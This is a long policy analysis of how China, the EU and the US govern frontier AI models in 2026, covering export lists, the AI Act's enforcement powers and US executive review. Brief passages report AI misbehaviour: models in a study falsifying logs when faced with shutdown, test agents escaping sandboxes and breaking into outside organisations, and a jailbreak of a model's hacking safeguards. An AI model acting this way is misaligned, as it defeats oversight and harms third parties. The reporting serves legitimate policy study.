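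The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published the proposal on 16 October as Announcement 48. It would add 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, information processing and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. The additions are still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the transaction.

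The proposed bans are fairly narrow. They include AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

More models would fall into the restricted class, which requires a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis of the annex for the magazine Nanfengchuang, gives three tests for a model's core technology, any one of which is enough:

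- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability among the top ten in the world

The first figure matches California's threshold for a frontier model. The third depends on how a model ranks against others, so a Chinese model could leave the restricted class simply because foreign competitors overtook it. By this reading, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below that limit, but its rank puts it in the restricted class.

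The tests for agents are more complicated. One covers planning technology that splits a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and completes at least 90 percent of those steps. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. Accuracy and completion scores depend heavily on which tasks the tester picks. During the registration period, exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Exporters would therefore often supply the scores themselves.

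### Why API access and published weights are exempt

Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the Ministry of Commerce's reasoning that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China, and that API access to a server in China does not move any.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software subscription | No export licence |
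| Light version running on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | No export licence |
| New open-source release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment of a restricted model abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Technology on the prohibited list | Ban |

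Requiring a licence for weights that are already public would achieve little, because nobody can recall them. The lenient treatment of new releases is harder to explain as a safety measure, because the ministry promises that a company can export the weights almost as soon as it reports the release. A private sale of the same model to one foreign customer would need an ordinary licence, even though that customer could at least sign a contract.

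The order makes more sense if the aim is to keep unpublished know-how and the companies that own it in China, while letting Chinese open models spread. The case of Manus, an agent developer, supports that reading. Its team built the product in China and moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. The NDRC's investment review office prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was over. 荣 treats the case as an important reason for the new controls. The draft is consistent with that view, since the events that now require registration include a transfer of ownership or control of Chinese technology to someone abroad.

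### What registration changed for DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the model developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, which is a stronger description than the official announcement supports. A company enters who is exporting what to whom, in which country, for what use and at what expected price, and the text does not provide for the ministry to decide on that entry.

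Little changed for users abroad, because they could already download DeepSeek's models or use them online. The ministry gained a record and early notice of any planned release that it might want to discuss with the company. The form suits a licensing deal much better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. The publicity came six days after the rule appeared and was probably meant to reassure foreign developers that Chinese companies would keep releasing open models.

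### What the companies still decide

People outside China often assume that the state controls everything its AI companies do, and this is close to true for the services they offer the public. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, inspect its provider and demand changes to what it will discuss. The state can also stop a multibillion-dollar deal without relying on an AI law, as the Manus case shows. The US administration similarly used powers that were not written for AI to make Anthropic withdraw a model. Chinese officials can also pressure a company without leaving a public record, so a gap in the rules does not prove that the company is free to act.

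Still, no published Chinese rule requires a state permit for a large training run. Companies choose how big a model to build, when to start using it internally and whether to publish the weights. They also have some influence on the rules. The commerce ministry consulted them before drafting the export list. An earlier draft of the regulation on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies finished in April, required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final version only requires companies to intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

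China also largely leaves testing for dangerous capabilities to the companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release and be more open about what the models can do. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had already signed the international commitments made in Seoul that year. Signatories face no set penalty for skipping a test.

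The filing system does little to make up for this. Its 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Some of the questions overlap with broader safety concerns, because a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is safer. The 2024 version of the standard also warned providers about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and about misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these risks.

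A bank of questions is the wrong way to test an agent, because a reviewer who reads only a chatbot's answers cannot see harmful actions it takes while carrying out a task. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that Concordia AI summarises, tested ten frontier models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases, and some falsified logs when faced with shutdown. The scenarios were designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the figure does not predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

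The CAC could add such tests without a new law, since it already has the filing procedure, the inspectors and a standards committee that has described the problem. But it would need people who can run long trials with agents, and it would still review only services meant for the mainland public. A company that offered its strongest model only to foreign customers through an API would not have to file, because no one in mainland China could use the model. Under the October draft, the company would not need an export licence either, because the weights would never leave the country.

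## The European Union: one regulator for general-purpose models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. A Chinese company that avoids the filing rules at home by serving only foreign customers is therefore still covered if some of those customers are in the EU. Companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

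### Why Brussels supervises the models

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with AI, and they can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need help with the model behind a product.

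According to recital 162, the EU has a single regulator for these models so that it can make the best use of expertise it has in one place. Few people can test a frontier model, and 27 national authorities would have to compete for them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this arrangement with data protection, where national regulators enforce the EU's rules and critics have accused some of them of making inconsistent decisions and devoting too few resources to the job.

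In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model underneath, so the Office supervises both. If another firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, a national authority still supervises the tool.

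For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. The articles on models don't give it this power of entry. But officials may use what they collect for any purpose of the Act, so an inspection about ChatGPT could also produce evidence about the model behind it.

### What a company must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform companies unless they carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes such a risk above a set threshold of training compute, which is now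 under review according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

Articles 52 and 55 add five duties for models with systemic risk:

1. **Notification.** The company tells the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. If the company stays silent, the Commission can designate the model itself.
2. **Evaluation.** The company tests the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
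3. **Risk reduction.** It assesses and reduces risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
4. **Incident reporting.** It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay.
5. **Security.** It protects the model and the hardware it runs on.

Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends. A company in the EU can release its model without waiting for the Commission to reply, whereas a company in China must wait for a filing number before releasing a chatbot. Of the five powers, the EU lacks only the power to permit.

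### How the Code of Practice treats risk

Article 55 doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, leaves most of that decision to the companies. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

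A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company defines its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and explains which level of risk it would accept and why. It should leave a margin for error. If a model exceeds the company's own limit, the company should hold it back or withdraw it until the risk is acceptable.

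The company sends this framework to the AI Office, and then a report on each model around the time of its release. The company should bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

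Under this arrangement, the Office has no official limit to measure a framework against. An official who thinks a company tolerates too much risk would have to argue from the general duty in Article 55. The Office sees the frameworks of all the signatories, so it can ask one company why its limits are looser than a competitor's, which is probably its best argument for now.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

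A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines say signatories will enjoy more trust, while other companies can expect more numerous and detailed requests for information, as Christoph notes. Signing doesn't prove compliance either, because recital 41 of the Omnibus states that a code gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by an implementing act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only has to publish its view of whether the Code is adequate.

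### From a letter to a recall

| Article | What the Commission or its advisers can do |
|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor compliance and receive complaints from companies that build on a model |
| 90 | Receive alerts about systemic risks from a panel of independent scientists |
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts |
| 93 | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
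| 101 | Fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents leave it unsure about compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets officials ask for access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the company's own staff have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging of what they do. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and prepare the model for them. On paper, the Commission has deeper access than either the US executive order or China's inspection rules provide.

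The Commission can "request" measures under Article 93 and fine a company that ignores the request. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

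In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a preliminary finding that the company broke the rules. This power is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for a model, but it may be legally fragile because the Act's own articles on models do not mention interim measures. A company that received such an order could argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot create the power.

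Fines take longer because the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages. Article 94 adds further procedural rights. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

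### Since 2 August 2026

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's new powers do not yet cover every model. The Omnibus attracted attention mainly because it postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 or 101.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. It describes one set of questions on the safety of the most advanced models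 and another on copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks.

The Office then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the original October report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

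Formal proceedings may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Both cases were therefore still at the Article 91 stage on 6 December, and there is no sign that the Commission has yet fined a company or ordered one to withdraw a model.

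Four months of letters is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of when its duties took effect for the largest platforms. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms began to take the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

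### Research before release and internal use

Both summer incidents happened during testing, which may put them outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. By then, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model also got into the systems of three real companies during a test.

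The Commission has some arguments on its side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's *development*, which would mean little if nothing before release were covered. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. A weaker argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and these agents got out into another company's network by accident.

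Whether the exception applies may depend largely on whether each model was already on sale. It covers work on a model before it reaches the market, so a company testing an unreleased prototype has a good claim to the exception. The claim is weaker if the company runs a risky test on a model it already sells.

The Act's treatment of internal use is also unsettled, as Kwon and Casper's disagreement with *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* shows. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets recital 97 to exempt a company's internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. On that reading, no frontier model could benefit from the exception.

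However, a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the Act also has a geographical gap. Its definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use only "in the Union". If a laboratory in San Francisco lets an unreleased model write code for its successor, and nobody in Europe uses the model or a service that depends on it, the Commission would struggle to show that the Act applies. It might have a stronger case if the company's engineers in Dublin or Paris used the same model. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

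### A regulator of models built elsewhere

Critics usually say the AI Office has few staff and little leverage over companies that are mostly American. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. If all the new staff joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people between them. The organisation Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

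The Omnibus acknowledged the problem by requiring that the Office have "adequate resources", but the same sentence makes this subject to the normal budget procedure. The Omnibus also gave the Office the additional systems to supervise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a team of this size could hardly run employee-level evaluations of 30 providers.

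Political pressure may constrain the Commission more than staff numbers do. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so if it fined OpenAI, it would have to deal with any American tariffs imposed in response. An independent agency would be less exposed to this pressure, but it would also have less political backing.

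Supporters of the Act reply that access to the EU market gives the Commission power over companies based elsewhere. A company has to accept the Act's rules to serve European customers, and the maximum fine depends on its worldwide turnover, not its sales in Europe. The information the Commission collects is also useful outside Europe, because developers normally serve the same model everywhere. If a test shows that a model can help someone build a weapon, that is also true of the model Americans and Indians use.

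This reply is convincing about the powers to see inside a model and set conditions, but weaker about the power to stop one. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but it cannot halt a training run in Texas, switch off an API for customers in Brazil or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Companies can also postpone or skip a European launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the Commission's letters, which was a small concession. A demand for their weights would be much harder to accept, and they would have to decide whether the European market was worth it.

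## The United States: executive review and export controls

Most of the frontier companies that the EU supervises from abroad are American, so the US government has direct jurisdiction over their offices, staff and contracts. But Congress has not passed a law on who may approve or stop a frontier model. Since June 2026, the administration has instead relied on an executive order about voluntary testing, a 2018 export law and private requests to companies.

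### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cyber defence, such as protecting government networks, hiring specialists and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with the release of models. The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to set up the following:

- **Benchmark.** A classified process measures a model's cyber capabilities. Officials share results with developers "as appropriate".
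- **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber agency, CISA.
- **Access.** A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give agencies access for up to 30 days. The agencies must protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
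- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose which organisations get the model early.

Section 3 ends with the sentence disclaiming any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The order does not specify how long access is limited to trusted partners, or what test result would entitle a developer to release the model publicly. It also gives the agencies no power to block a release, so releasing a model that alarmed the testers would not violate the order. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could fall outside the category.

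The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, was for government agencies and selected companies. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. A researcher at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

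The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter.

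At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff.

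Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule in the export regulations that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

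Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Under the letter, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a user in Shanghai. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit, the company had ninety minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the letter did not cover.

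Anthropic could apply for licences through an online portal, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the licence requirement. The controls would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Commerce questioning what this new use of export controls would mean for the rest of the industry.

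On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (Quartz, 2026) use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, and that he could change the list of approved users at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had resolved the concerns about the jailbreak.

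On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The episode had lasted 18 days.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group of partners, as the government had asked. The company had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

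OpenAI described the limited launch as a response to a request, not an order. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, believes the two sides negotiated a private agreement. Either way, OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose two products in one evening. The company called the arrangement a short-term step towards a repeatable process for future releases.

### Whether using a model is an export

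Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling when it restricts a model.

| Possible "export" | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | People who receive or handle a copy, including foreign staff | An API user never receives them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | The June letter covered whole models, not particular outputs |
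| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export |

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have ended public access to Fable, and it would have blocked access for some of the researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce needed one of the other two theories to justify what it did.

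The government can argue that repeated access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Mayer Brown also thinks the public record gives some basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could exploit these models.

The case against treating access to a model as an export is stronger. Three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls, and they were still on Commerce's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct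 the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should arguably not count as a deemed export just because users could distill the model.

Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to remote access. The bill would make little sense if Commerce already had that power. The choice of the military-intelligence rule is also odd, because that rule concerns particular countries and the letter applied to citizens of all countries.

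China's draft export rules treat API access in the opposite way. If neither country changes its position, an American company could need a licence to let a foreigner query its model, while a Chinese competitor would not.

Legion LegalTech, a customer company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week after the filing, which may leave the court with little reason to decide the question.

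### Constitutional objections

The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. If a model's software or answers count as protected speech, a licensing scheme would need clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The June letter did none of this well, and it did not give Anthropic details of the security concern. However, it is still unsettled how far a model's answers count as speech. The government could also reply that it was restricting a hacking tool whose output is closer to a working device than to an opinion.

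Another objection concerns the separation of powers. The Supreme Court expects Congress to give clear authorization before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding when companies may release frontier models is probably such a power, and neither provision Lutnick cited mentions AI models. An analysis at Just Security notes that Order 14409 invokes no specific statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn its voluntary review into a mandatory permit.

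A court can block a government action only if somebody challenges it. Anthropic complied with the June directive and negotiated, and OpenAI accepted a 12-day delay. A frontier company loses more from months without its best product than it could gain from a favourable ruling, so the administration may be able to use a legally doubtful power for a long time.

### The case for calling it licensing

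The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now in effect runs a licensing system, in which officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says the steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone, because companies know what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It worries more about favouritism, such as officials approving only one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election.

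The administration answers that developers take part voluntarily, as the order states. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the June directive before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He also said that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications.

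When a congressman asked how the government would get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer weakens the claim that the review is voluntary.

Still, the term "licensing" only partly fits. A company that skips the review breaks no published rule, and companies don't have to apply before training a model or using it internally. The government would have to act against each model separately and on contestable legal grounds. Companies also lack the protections a licensing law would normally give them, such as published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. Several bills in Congress would create one.

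### What remains secret

The White House finished the framework that section 3 called for by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting in August then agreed to the arrangement.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The order instead relies on a cyber benchmark. The framework also calls for secure storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access during the 30-day review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so the review would come too late to affect months of internal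 use.

The review excludes open-weight models, so a developer could in principle avoid it by publishing its model's weights, the only form of release that no government can reverse. China's draft export rules have a similar weakness.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages that month, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it is withholding:

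- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from 24 May, the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model

Even without their text, the messages show that officials were approving partners by 25 June, the date of the first message and five weeks before the framework existed. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted by companies, which suggests that companies propose customers and the government decides which of them may go first.

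The government's main reason for secrecy is national security, but the exemption it cites covers only properly classified information. In August, a White House official suggested the document was unclassified, telling reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

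There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and companies that wanted to train their models for the test. Those reasons hardly apply to disclosing who reviews a model, how long they take and what a company can do if it disagrees.

The terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, are also secret. Companies that share information through it appear to depend on a 2015 law that shields them from liability. Congress has kept renewing that law for short periods, and it lapsed for about six weeks in 2025.

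### Sharing models with foreign governments

US allies were not told whether the framework lets companies show them a model before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed model sharing with other governments as an unresolved issue.

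This matters most for the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Order 14409 does not mention foreign governments. Protect Democracy reads it as giving US agencies exclusive access for up to 30 days, which would make the British testers wait. But the order does not use the word "exclusive", and a company could argue that a safety test is not a "release". The US government could also name the institute as a trusted partner.

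Export law is a more serious obstacle. While the June controls applied, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign government use either model. An American company could likewise need a licence if the European Commission used its new power to ask for access to a model's weights. Sending weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, and Commerce can impose a licence requirement with a single letter. The United States could therefore prevent a European inspection without disputing the EU's right to carry it out.

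### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

The administration and Anthropic were already in dispute before the export directive, over whether a company may restrict how the government uses its model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

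Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law was written before AI could analyse so much data about people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

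On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had imposed them without first giving it a fair hearing. Officials had justified the measures in a single four-page memorandum, most of which they no longer defended. They had claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it lacked the access to do so.

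The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. It upheld a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

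Neither ruling requires the department to buy a model on terms it dislikes. The California judge called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The courts disagree about what the government can do to a company beyond choosing another vendor. If the appeals ruling stands, a company can still refuse a military use, but it may lose its defence contracts and its subcontracting work on other companies' defence contracts.

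The California record also suggests that Anthropic had less control over military use than the dispute implies. Its limits existed only in its contract. It could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not technically block forbidden uses. Once a model runs on a government's own classified systems, the company mostly has to trust the government to follow the contract.

### Which federal bodies decide

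| Body | Role | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designates covered frontier models | Not under Order 14409 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Helps clear trusted partners | It can influence who gets early access |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Requires licences for exports | Yes in practice, on disputed legal grounds |
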